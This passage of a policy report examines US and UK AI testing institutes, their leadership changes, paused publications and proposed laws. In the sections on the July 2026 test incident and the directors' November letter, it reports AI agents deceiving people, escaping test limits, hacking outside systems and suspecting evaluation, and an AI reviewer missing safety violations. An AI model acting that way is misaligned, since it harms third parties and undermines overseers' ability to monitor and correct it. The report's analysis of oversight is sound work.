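The last question is awkward for the administration because, in its 2025 AI Action Plan, it told the institute to study Chinese models for censorship and publish the results "as appropriate". That wording lets officials withhold a report but doesn't explain why they would want to.

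Khanna asked for answers by 1 September, but the department does not appear to have given any publicly. This may be its usual practice. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests "in nearly two years", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Khanna and Lofgren were in the House minority, so neither could force the department to answer.

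### Why reports might have stopped

The June order came before Fall's resignation in July, so the resignation can't have caused the order. Fall might have resigned because of the order, but nobody has published evidence of that. The institute was publishing again three days before Fall left.

White House involvement is the best explanation for the June pause. It is the reason given in the original news report, it fits the timing of the executive order, and a Republican senator took it seriously enough to write to the officials concerned. Cairncross and Kratsios had reportedly been involved since about April. If these accounts are right, a permanent director would probably have received the same instruction and would have had to obey it or risk being replaced.

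Classification could explain some of what is missing. The institute's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and the NSA now has a larger role in this work. A detailed account of how a new American model breaks into networks might help an attacker. But classification doesn't explain the missing censorship results, because anyone can ask a Chinese chatbot about Tiananmen Square and publish the answer.

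Confidentiality agreements with companies could explain why the institute no longer publishes separate reports on American models. A developer may not want a government report on a model's weaknesses to come out the week it launches. However, Anthropic and OpenAI accepted publication in 2024, and the institute still publishes some scores for their models when it compares them with Chinese ones. Confidentiality also explains a steady lack of reports better than it explains a sudden order in June.

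Staff losses would slow everything down but probably matter less. The institute produced its Kimi K3 results within a week of the model's release and published four evaluations in 2026, the same number NIST expects for 2027 if Congress provides no extra money.

The new task list of June 2025 best explains why the institute switched to evaluating Chinese models. Lutnick told the institute to assess foreign rivals, and every evaluation it has published since has done so. The switch began while the institute had no announced head, so a director's preferences can't explain it.

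The department has since made it easier to hold results back. On 19 August 2026 it removed language against political interference from its scientific integrity policy, including a promise to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The senators were mainly concerned about the census and economic statistics, but Senator Wyden's office (2026) named NIST among the bodies at risk. The change came two months after the halt, so it can't have caused it, but testers whose reports are withheld in future will have a weaker rule to appeal to.

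### What the record can show about leadership

The eight-month gap in publication in 2025 is weak evidence about leadership, because Kelly left around the same time as the change of president, the dismissals of new staff and the new task list. Any of these could have stopped publication for months.

Fall's departure is a fairer test of what losing a director does, because much less changed around it. The institute published no less afterwards, and its work on incident guidance continued under the new head. Peter Cihon, an institute official, presented early work on the guidance at a workshop on 14 May (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*), and the institute published guidance with the NSA (2026) in October. Losing a director therefore doesn't always stop an institute from publishing or finishing a project.

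One institute's record can't support much more than this. Fall had the job for only three months, which may be too short for anyone to become hard to replace. Nobody knows what a permanent director would have achieved in the same months, or whether the unpublished tests became worse. The list also doesn't show projects that a permanent director would have started and an acting one did not, and those are what a long vacancy would be most likely to prevent.

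### Influence on companies and government

The clearest example of the institute's influence comes from a period in 2025 when it had no announced head and was publishing no evaluations. OpenAI reported that September that the institute's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This case shows that the institute can be useful, but not how often it is, because companies have good reason to publicise findings they acted on and keep quiet about those they ignored.

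Other agencies have started to use the institute's work, or plan to. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, the institute is to support evaluations of AI products for USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out AI tools. A company that does badly in these evaluations might lose government customers, though the agreement doesn't show that any agency has rejected a product because of one.

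The work on incidents has progressed further. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people attended the workshop in May and that NIST now plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cyber-attacks. Many organisations follow NIST's cybersecurity guidance voluntarily, so a few paragraphs in those guidelines might change more behaviour than a new report on AI.

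People outside the executive branch also use the published evaluations. Budd cited the DeepSeek evaluation in the June letter, and Anthropic's researchers cited the GLM-5.3 results within two weeks. British testers have independently reached similar conclusions. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. The American institute matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of a model released four months earlier. This agreement makes it less likely that anyone in Washington altered the American result.

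Transformer concludes that the American system for vetting models has "little influence over real outcomes". This understates its influence on individual faults, as the ChatGPT Agent case shows, but seems right about the largest decisions. There is no public case of the institute's tests delaying or stopping the release of an American model. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export licences and never said whether its testers had recommended the restrictions.

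## The UK institute and the international network through changes of government

Since November 2023, the UK institute has worked under three prime ministers, Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, and has changed its name, host body and directors. Yet it has published more each year. It had two slow periods, one around the 2024 election and one after an accident in its own tests in July 2026. But all three prime ministers wanted the institute to succeed, so Britain's record is weak evidence of how a testing body would fare under a government that did not want it to succeed.

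### Output around each change

Starmer's Labour Party defeated Sunak's Conservatives in the general election of July 2024. Burnham, also Labour, succeeded Starmer two years later, so only the first change of prime minister was between parties. The science secretary, who oversees the institute, also changed, from Michelle Donelan to Peter Kyle and then, in September 2025, to Liz Kendall. Kanishka Narayan, the responsible minister since July 2026, already knew the subject because he had answered for Starmer's government in the December 2025 debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025).

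The AI Security Institute's blog lists 97 posts from February 2024 to 26 October 2026. The institute published 23 of them in 2024, 33 in 2025 and 41 in the first ten months of 2026, so its monthly rate nearly doubled between 2024 and 2026.

| Change | Posts in the three months before | Posts in the three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Starmer takes office, July 2024 | 4 | 6 |
| New name, February 2025 | 6 | 5 |
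| Kendall replaces Kyle, September 2025 | 9 | 9 |
| Burnham takes office and moves the institute, July 2026 | 14 | 10 |

Some posts have no date in the list, so the table places them by their position, and a count could be off by one or two.

The first row doesn't show that the institute posted nothing for 95 days after 20 May 2024, its longest gap between posts. Sunak called the election on 22 May, and civil servants have to avoid announcements that might affect a campaign, which explains the first six weeks. The other seven weeks came after Starmer took office, when new ministers were settling in and many officials were on holiday.

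Work already in progress continued after that election. Under Sunak, the institute had coordinated the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The final version came out under Starmer, and Kyle (2025) sent a copy to a Commons committee that January.

The fall in 2026 is sharper than the table shows, because four of the ten posts came out in the first three days and staff must have prepared them under Starmer. From 24 July to 27 September the institute published only two posts, compared with four or five in the same weeks of 2025, so summer holidays do not fully explain the fall. The move to the Cabinet Office may have taken up managers' time. But on 28 July the institute discovered a serious accident in its own testing, which led it to stop some evaluations and tighten its security. The accident is probably the better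 explanation, since several of the next posts were about it or similar behaviour by AI agents. In October the institute published six posts.

The subject of the institute's publications also changed, which a simple count doesn't show. In late 2024 it published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, both carried out with the US institute. It then went about 11 months without a post devoted to testing a named company's latest models, until it published results for three Claude models in November 2025. It published plenty of other research during that time, so a lack of staff probably doesn't explain the gap. The gap began shortly before the US changed presidents, and the UK institute may have needed time to agree new terms with the companies.

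### The main work

Inspect is free software for testing AI models. A tester gives it a set of tasks, then chooses how the model will attempt them (with or without tools, for example) and how to score the results, which another model can do. The institute released Inspect in April 2024, when Sunak was prime minister, and under Starmer it added dozens of ready-made tests and a toolkit for isolating AI agents while they work.

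*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's tools. This influence is modest but durable, because people who use Inspect, one of these tools, could keep using it even if a minister closed the institute.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025 and covers two years of research on more than 30 models. The testers ran each task ten times on each model, except where a chart's caption gives another number.

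| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | Just over 10% success, early 2024 | 50%, 2025 |
| Skills a model would need to copy itself | 5% success, 2023 | 60%, 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts, 2022 | 60% above them, 2025 |

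The experts scored only 38% on the biology questions, so a model that beat them by 60% got about 61%.

The institute also tested whether models help non-experts write a laboratory plan for a virus experiment. Some participants used a frontier model, and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times higher with the model (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9). Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, so the result doesn't show that a beginner could do the experiment.

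Safeguards had improved as well. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. But the institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

The institute deliberately avoided comparing particular companies in this work. That probably makes it easier for the companies to cooperate, but it also means the work doesn't show which one has the weakest safeguards. The US institute's reports on Chinese models are more useful in that respect.

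In the same month, *Science* published the institute's persuasion study. Nearly 77,000 people took part in three experiments, in which 19 models argued about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The institute published the study even though the subject was politically sensitive and ministers had just told it to stay away from bias and free speech.

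In 2026, UK AISI ran its own tests, using both separate hacking tasks and simulated networks, to measure the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models. Its Trends Report had relied on outside data to put the general gap at four to eight months. The institute warned that defenders now have less time to prepare before a new kind of attack becomes widely available. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the open models were also much cheaper to run, and that their safeguards were easy to bypass because nobody controls access.

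### The accident of July 2026

In late July 2026 the institute was comparing two simulated networks by asking seven models to hack them. It ran the test 122 times. The testers had given the models access to the real internet so they could download tools, and had switched off some of the filters that normally block hacking.

On 28 July the security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team found that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent had posed as several invented people to press a volunteer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused the code. The institute shut everything down within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun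 three days earlier.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in ten of the 122 runs. Seventeen came from nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), and two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the difference between the two rates is less informative than it looks.

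The institute was partly to blame. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and no system monitored them as they worked. The institute admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation.

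The accident happened a week after the move to the Cabinet Office, and the institute had disclosed it by 6 August, when *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported on it. An institute under pressure to make its new ministers look good might have waited longer, although hiding the accident would have been difficult because people outside government had already met the agents online and GitHub, which hosted the project, also knew. The institute also planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

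The mistake was useful in one respect, because the institute saw an agent deceive real people without being instructed to. Seven months earlier, in December 2025, it had reported no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or hide their abilities. In September 2026 it tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that the model attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

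### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November to warn that AI capabilities might soon advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though they said they "remain highly uncertain". They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which was speeding up development. If AI could eventually build better AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement, people would have less time to notice and correct problems.

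In the UK institute's own hacking tests, the length of task that models could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in less than five, according to Woollacott (2026) in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Doubling every eight months would make tasks nearly three times as long in a year, while doubling every five months would make them more than five times as long. The strongest models since February had improved faster still.

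Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, describes other evidence:

- AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.
- OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, leaving out shares.
- When the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of AI behaviour, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them. When it could also see the model's written reasoning, it missed 51%.
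- GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs.

The third item matters because people can't read everything that thousands of agents do, so companies may need AI reviewers. A reviewer that misses half the violations is a poor safeguard, and strangely, extra information made this one worse.

Burnham quoted the letter the next day to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. He proposed four principles for an international agreement: people should keep control of AI at every level, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the principles in full. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies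 to seek a "Manchester Compact".

It would be easy to credit all of this to the letter, but much of it had begun earlier.

| Announcement on 30 November | Earlier event |
|---|---|
| AI at the top of the G20 agenda | Burnham had promised this in September |
| Four principles | A Commons committee had proposed similar ideas on 18 November |
| Technical standards from the institute before the G20 meeting in Miami in December | The institute had set out its work on best practice on 12 October |
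| Reviews of government cyber defences | An attack, probably with AI tools, had hit the work and pensions department the week before |
| Cabinet committee on AI | None known |

Burnham had also spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A government doesn't usually prepare a new Cabinet committee and a diplomatic campaign overnight, so most likely officials planned the speech first and the letter gave the public the evidence for it.

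The institute still had influence, mostly through months of advice. Burnham told the committee that the intervention had come from the institute, from conversations with company leaders and from other leaders. A prime minister who relied only on the companies would have had trouble showing that their warnings were more than marketing. The institute's directors could tell him what their own staff had measured and let him publish it.

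Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he didn't announce any power to make them accept it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged the world couldn't wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027. The letter helped to change what the prime minister talked about, but it is too early to know whether companies will act differently because of it.

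### Criticism of an institute without legal powers

In May 2024, a Commons committee reported that some developers had not let the institute, then less than a year old, test their models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley Park. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee wanted the next government to name those developers.

The next government seemed to agree that voluntary promises were not enough. In January 2025 it accepted that Britain needed an AI law and said it would soon consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). By November 2026 Britain still had no such law.

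In a December 2025 debate, an MP objected to the institute's shift from safety to security and argued that the two deserved equal importance, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025). The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) credits the government with reducing some risks, especially to national security, but warns that people who suffer discrimination from AI systems may have no way to get redress, partly because no single body coordinates regulation.

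Accidents in the summer of 2026 gave critics of voluntary testing stronger evidence. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether Britain had adequate rules for reporting such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

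On 13 October the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from the companies and finally from the institute (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee's report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), calls the institute's work "invaluable" but lists ten gaps in the system around it. Britain has no legal power to get access to models, no compulsory reporting of AI incidents and no power to stop a release.

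The committee's argument goes roughly like this:

1. The institute sees new models only because companies choose to cooperate.
2. A company can stop cooperating, or keep an accident quiet, without breaking any law.
3. Even when the institute gets a model and finds it unsafe, the company can disagree and release it anyway.
4. Decisions about how much risk society should accept belong to a government that answers to Parliament.
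5. Therefore, voluntary testing needs a law behind it.

The third step is the most serious because better relations with companies can't fix it. Even an institute with perfect access may be unable to stop a dangerous model from going on sale.

The usual objection, that British law has limited reach, is stronger against demands for early access than against the committee's other ideas. Most leading models come from American and Chinese companies, and a rule for models on sale in Britain would probably not have covered the withheld Mythos 5.1, for example, because Anthropic wasn't selling it there. But Britain could require any company that sells a model to its hospitals or banks to report accidents, and most companies would probably comply to keep the customers.

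Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but want it to prove its value beyond its relationships with a few frontier developers.

Narayan (2026) told the business committee in September that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which does not commit them to any. In October the AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not trying to mandate requirements for developers, but hoped that best practice worked out with industry might later feed into formal standards.

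*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in October that ministers planned changes to the law and a new way of responding to incidents. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services, data centres and some of their suppliers report serious attacks within 24 hours. That would help the victims of an AI agent, but the bill, as the Prime Minister's Office describes it, would not give the institute the right to test an agent. Burnham's principle of independent checks goes further, since he suggested that experts might work inside the AI companies, but for now it is a proposal for an international agreement. Governments normally have two months to answer a committee report, so a fuller reply should come in January 2027.

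### The international network

Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to form a network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November with the United States as chair. The network has no power over its members. Its main use is to let them compare testing methods, because two institutes that test the same model in different ways can get different results, and neither can tell alone which is right.

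American leadership did not last. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled plans for staff from the US institute to attend an AI summit in Paris. Vice President JD Vance went, and told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Elizabeth Kelly had left the institute days earlier, so it had no permanent director to argue for the trip. A permanent director would probably not have changed the result, given that Vance was publicly rejecting the subject.

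Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration on AI, and three days later Kyle took "safety" out of the British institute's name. Unlike the United States, though, Britain kept its testers working with their foreign counterparts.

In July 2025 the network published a report on a joint exercise in testing AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two models in nine languages, and Britain led the part on hacking. The participants cared more about whether their testing methods worked than about the models' scores. They also tested whether one model could reliably judge another's behaviour. Small institutes without their own language experts or hackers probably gain a lot from exercises like this.

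In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name as well, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name describes the joint work fairly well, and it presumably made membership easier for an American administration that disliked the word "safety". Britain was an obvious choice to coordinate because it had the largest technical staff among the national institutes, while the US institute had no announced head. But American policy had changed too, so the vacancy may not have affected the choice.

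The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common evaluation methods. The British institute published its account of the meeting on 23 July, the same day it and the US institute released joint results on Kimi K3. Two months later, the White House put a temporary hold on British access to new models. American technical staff are therefore still useful partners, but the network does not oblige their government to cooperate with Britain.

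Britain has also made bilateral agreements that don't depend on the US government. In May 2026 it agreed to share research with Australia's institute, and in June it issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany. Burnham extended this approach in November by offering other countries access to the institute's expertise.

### Why the British institute kept working

Money helped the UK institute keep publishing, but steady funding alone doesn't prevent a gap. Sunak, Starmer and Burnham each gave the institute or its forerunner a large sum, and the institute could hardly have published 41 posts in ten months on the American budget. The US institute had about $10 million both before and after the change of president in January 2025, yet it published no evaluations or guidance for about eight months.

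The size of the technical team probably explains more. An institute with many teams can publish one team's research while another waits for a minister's decision. The British record fits this fairly well. The longest silence came in 2024, when the institute had a little over 30 technical researchers, and the arrival of a new science secretary in September 2025 made no visible difference. The comparison is imperfect because an election restricted announcements in 2024 but not in 2025. A large team also didn't prevent the slow weeks of August and September 2026, when one accident affected testing across the institute.

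Having career officials as directors does less than it might seem to explain the UK institute's continuity through the change of government. A new prime minister can't easily dismiss them, but the directors changed anyway, with no obvious fall in output. Ian Hogarth, the chair, lacked that protection but kept his post when Labour took over, so the new ministers must have been content with how the institute was run.

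There is decent evidence that all the main parties support the institute. An opposition speaker in the December 2025 debate praised the previous government for founding it, according to Parallel Parliament. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that a minister paid tribute to it in the Commons in May 2026. Burnham gave Sunak credit for it in front of the Liaison Committee. The committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth* has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Labour also kept the institute's chair in post and gave the institute more money than Sunak had, which is stronger evidence than praise.

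Political support also explains the other advantages. It kept the institute funded, and the funding paid for the large team. In the United States, the new administration distrusted the purpose of the institute it inherited, and a bigger budget or a civil servant as director would not have changed that.

The parties may agree about the institute partly because it can't force anyone to do anything. They have disagreed about regulation. In late 2023, according to a UK Parliament transcript, Donelan told a Commons committee that there would be no AI bill that session and pointed to spending on AI safety instead. A little over a year later, Starmer's government promised binding rules. Some of the institute's supporters now want Parliament to give it power over companies, which would probably bring it more political opposition.

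## Proposals to protect institutes from turnover

In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill that would put the US institute into law. Under the bill, a commerce secretary could still dismiss the director, and officials could still withhold reports. Four days after the committee's approval, the Supreme Court made it much harder for Congress to protect the heads of federal agencies from dismissal. Britain faces no such constitutional obstacle. Its government once promised to put its institute into law, but by 2025 it was no longer committing to do so.

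### What the House bill would change

A founding statute would stop officials from closing an institute or changing its mission by announcement. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST, giving the U.S. institute its fourth name. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the bill, wants to make the institute's work on evaluations and standards permanent, according to MeriTalk.

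The draft of 16 June would give the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, three months to appoint a director with suitable experience. It does not set a term of office, specify grounds for dismissal or create a deputy post. The three-month deadline covers only the first appointment, so a later secretary could leave the director's post empty for years.

The draft would require the director to test frontier models from American companies as well as foreign adversaries, which matters because every model the institute has publicly evaluated since 2024 has been Chinese. Other duties include offering companies voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified tests, helping NIST's laboratories with standards, and comparing American and foreign progress. The draft gives the director no regulatory or enforcement power.

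The director would also get a place in any White House-led process on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. This may be the most useful protection in the bill, because superiors in the Commerce Department could not block a warning. But a director who reported to the council against the secretary's wishes could lose the job immediately.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032 and let the institute hire up to 15 technical experts outside the ordinary civil service rules, with pay as high as the vice president's official salary. The whole section would expire five years after becoming law. If President Trump signed it in December 2026, it would lapse in December 2031, about three months into the last budget year for which it authorises money.

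The draft does little to settle whether the institute belongs in NIST. It would allow, but not require, the secretary to study moving the institute to another Commerce Department agency or making it a separate agency within the department, and to recommend what powers and money it needs. Congress would receive any study within 30 days of its completion. The study wouldn't have to consider moving the institute out of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business.

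| Past event | Would the June draft have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Renamings of 2025 and 2026 | Largely, since only Congress could change the legal name |
| New task list of 2025 | Partly, since the law would fix the main duties but not the priorities |
| Removal of Collin Burns after four days | No |
| Vacancy of more than 14 months after Elizabeth Kelly left | No, unless Kelly's successor had been the first director under the law |
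| Pause in public reports, June 2026 | No |
| Informal reporting to the White House | No |

One objection to any such law is that it will go out of date, because Congress may take years to amend a definition that made sense when it passed. The draft deals with this fairly well by letting the director define which systems count as frontier systems and update the definition. It is weaker in that it fixes the institute's duties but lets one politician choose and replace the director.

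### The bill's chances in Congress

Obernolte and four co-sponsors, one of them a Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June. A week later the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0, after replacing the text with a version that made "conforming and technical changes". Members added work on standards for AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on AI systems that do AI research, but nothing about the director's job security.

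Obernolte also proposed removing the limit of 15 experts, then withdrew the amendment because nobody knew the right number, Roll Call reported. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, supported more money but did not want the sum to endanger the bill. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* bases the case for the institute on cybersecurity and competition with China. That argument probably helps the institute with Republicans who dislike regulation.

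The U.S. Senate's counterpart, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would do less for the institute's leadership because it would put the institute under the director of NIST and create no separate head. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the bill that February. Its section on the institute has no expiry date, which is an advantage over the House version. But under the bill, only the institute and the company itself could access a company's confidential material, so testers might be unable to share it with weapons experts at other agencies.

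A software industry association supports the Senate bill and argues that NIST lacks resources, according to the Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026).

Two earlier bills won committee approval in 2024 but did not become law. The Senate Commerce Committee passed a version of the Senate bill by voice vote, as MeriTalk reported. The House Science Committee approved a bill to establish a similar centre, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*.

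Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will control both houses, so Maria Cantwell, a sponsor of the Senate bill and the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, may return as the committee's chair.

Cantwell now wants more than the voluntary standards in that bill. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a plan, not yet in legislative form, under which NIST would set safety standards for frontier models. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, auditors would check compliance, and developers would have to report safety incidents. A committee aide said penalties could be civil or criminal.

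A plan like this would make the institute or its host more important, but also more controversial. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the committee until January, wants a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework is worth having only if it overrides state laws. Many Democrats are unlikely to give up state rules unless the federal ones are strong.

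Obernolte has already combined these subjects in a broader draft with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would establish the institute by law, require outside audits of frontier developers and replace state laws on model development. In July, lawmakers introduced its audit and transparency provisions separately, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

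Some Republicans are interested in going further than the White House would like. Seven of the 26 founding members of a House caucus on AI safety, launched on 19 November, are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

A short bill that establishes the institute without giving it power over companies has a decent chance of passing in 2027. It would probably be less likely to pass if its sponsors tied it to compulsory testing or to a dispute over state laws.

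### Fixed terms and protection from dismissal

A fixed term would give a director time to finish long projects and let companies and recruits know who was likely to be in charge next year. Congress could set a term of, say, five years so that it overlapped a change of president, but neither House text does so.

A fixed term protects a director only if the law also limits the reasons for dismissal, usually to neglect of duty, inefficiency or misconduct. Lawyers call this for-cause protection. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term but no such protection, and Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term.

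The Constitution now limits where Congress can use it. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down for-cause protection for the commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had supported protection for similar bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the Court's reasoning:

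1. The Constitution gives executive power to the president alone.
2. Officials who use that power must therefore answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them.
3. The commission makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, all of which are uses of executive power.
4. Congress therefore can't stop the president from dismissing its commissioners at will.

The three dissenting justices objected that the ruling upset more than a century of practice and left unclear which other officials had lost their protection.

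The US institute may be in a different position, because it can't make rules or punish companies. According to Ballotpedia, the Court accepted that some offices created by Congress may carry no executive power. It also didn't settle the status of "inferior officers", who work under a supervisor below the president. A director appointed by the commerce secretary would probably be one, if the job counts as an office. Before the ruling, the Court had recognised that Congress could protect some inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role.

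On the same day, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". An institute founded in 2023 would struggle to claim a similar tradition.

Congress could therefore try for-cause protection for a director who only tests models and reports the results, but the protection would probably be challenged in court. It would be harder to defend if Congress gave the institute more power. Under the broader House draft, the institute would license outside auditors, discipline them and refer developers to the Attorney General. A court would be more likely to call those powers executive, so Congress may have to choose between granting them and protecting the director from removal.

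Protecting directors from dismissal also raises a democratic objection in any country. Voters can't remove a director, so they need to be able to remove the politician who can. For-cause protection could keep a poor director in office for years, since weak judgement is hard to prove as neglect. This is a good argument against long, secure terms, but a less convincing one against a three-year term with a public explanation for any early dismissal. That arrangement would leave the final decision with the minister and make a four-day appointment embarrassing.

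Congress could instead require Senate confirmation for an institute's head, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the remaining options. Senators would hear about a nominee's past employers before the appointment. But confirmation takes time, and research on other agencies gives more reason to worry about long vacancies than about frequent changes of head.

### A career deputy

A permanent deputy from the civil service would preserve the institute's knowledge and contacts when a director left. The law could make the deputy acting head automatically, so that the secretary would not have to find somebody in a hurry or give the job to the head of NIST, as happened in July 2026. Lewis found that managers with experience in their own bureau ran programmes that received higher grades, which gives the idea some support. The draft House bill does not include such a post.

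However, a good deputy might prolong the vacancy, because the secretary would feel less pressure to fill it. Like most acting heads, the deputy would also have trouble making long-term commitments. Congress could reduce both problems by setting a deadline for every appointment, not just the first, and by giving the deputy full authority if the secretary missed it.

Civil service status might also become less secure. The Congressional Research Service warns that the reasoning in *Slaughter* may have implications for the rules that protect ordinary federal employees. Still, a career deputy costs little and doesn't depend on Congress prevailing in a dispute over the president's powers. Britain already gets part of the benefit by having two directors.

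### A duty to publish

A duty to publish is meant to keep results from being suppressed when a new director can't prevent it or the previous director was ordered to accept it. The draft House bill requires the institute to publish standards and guidelines but leaves evaluations to the director's discretion, so officials who wanted to repeat the pause of June 2026 would only need to persuade or replace the director.

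The broader House draft goes a little further and would require periodic reports summarising the findings of outside audits, with redactions for trade secrets, national security and public safety. A summary of many audits would show whether the industry was improving, but a hospital might not learn from it which model to avoid.

Politicians from both parties, including Ted Budd and Ro Khanna, want more openness. In a story published by ABC News, the Associated Press compares the institute with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data.

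The comparison with car testing makes an AI institute look more independent than it is, because the agency can buy a car from a dealer, while the institute needs a company to lend it an unreleased model. A company that expected a harsh public report might stop lending. To reassure companies, the House draft would bar the institute from publishing information they supply unless they consent. A company could argue that this rule covers test scores from a borrowed model, which would let it block publication of the most interesting results.

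A better rule would treat the company's secrets separately from the government's findings. The institute could publish its main results a month after a model's release, leave out details that would help an attacker, and give the full report to a few members of Congress in confidence. It could also list the completed tests whose results it had withheld and explain why it withheld each one. Some companies might still refuse to cooperate, so the rule would work best if they also had a legal duty to provide access.

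### Money for several years

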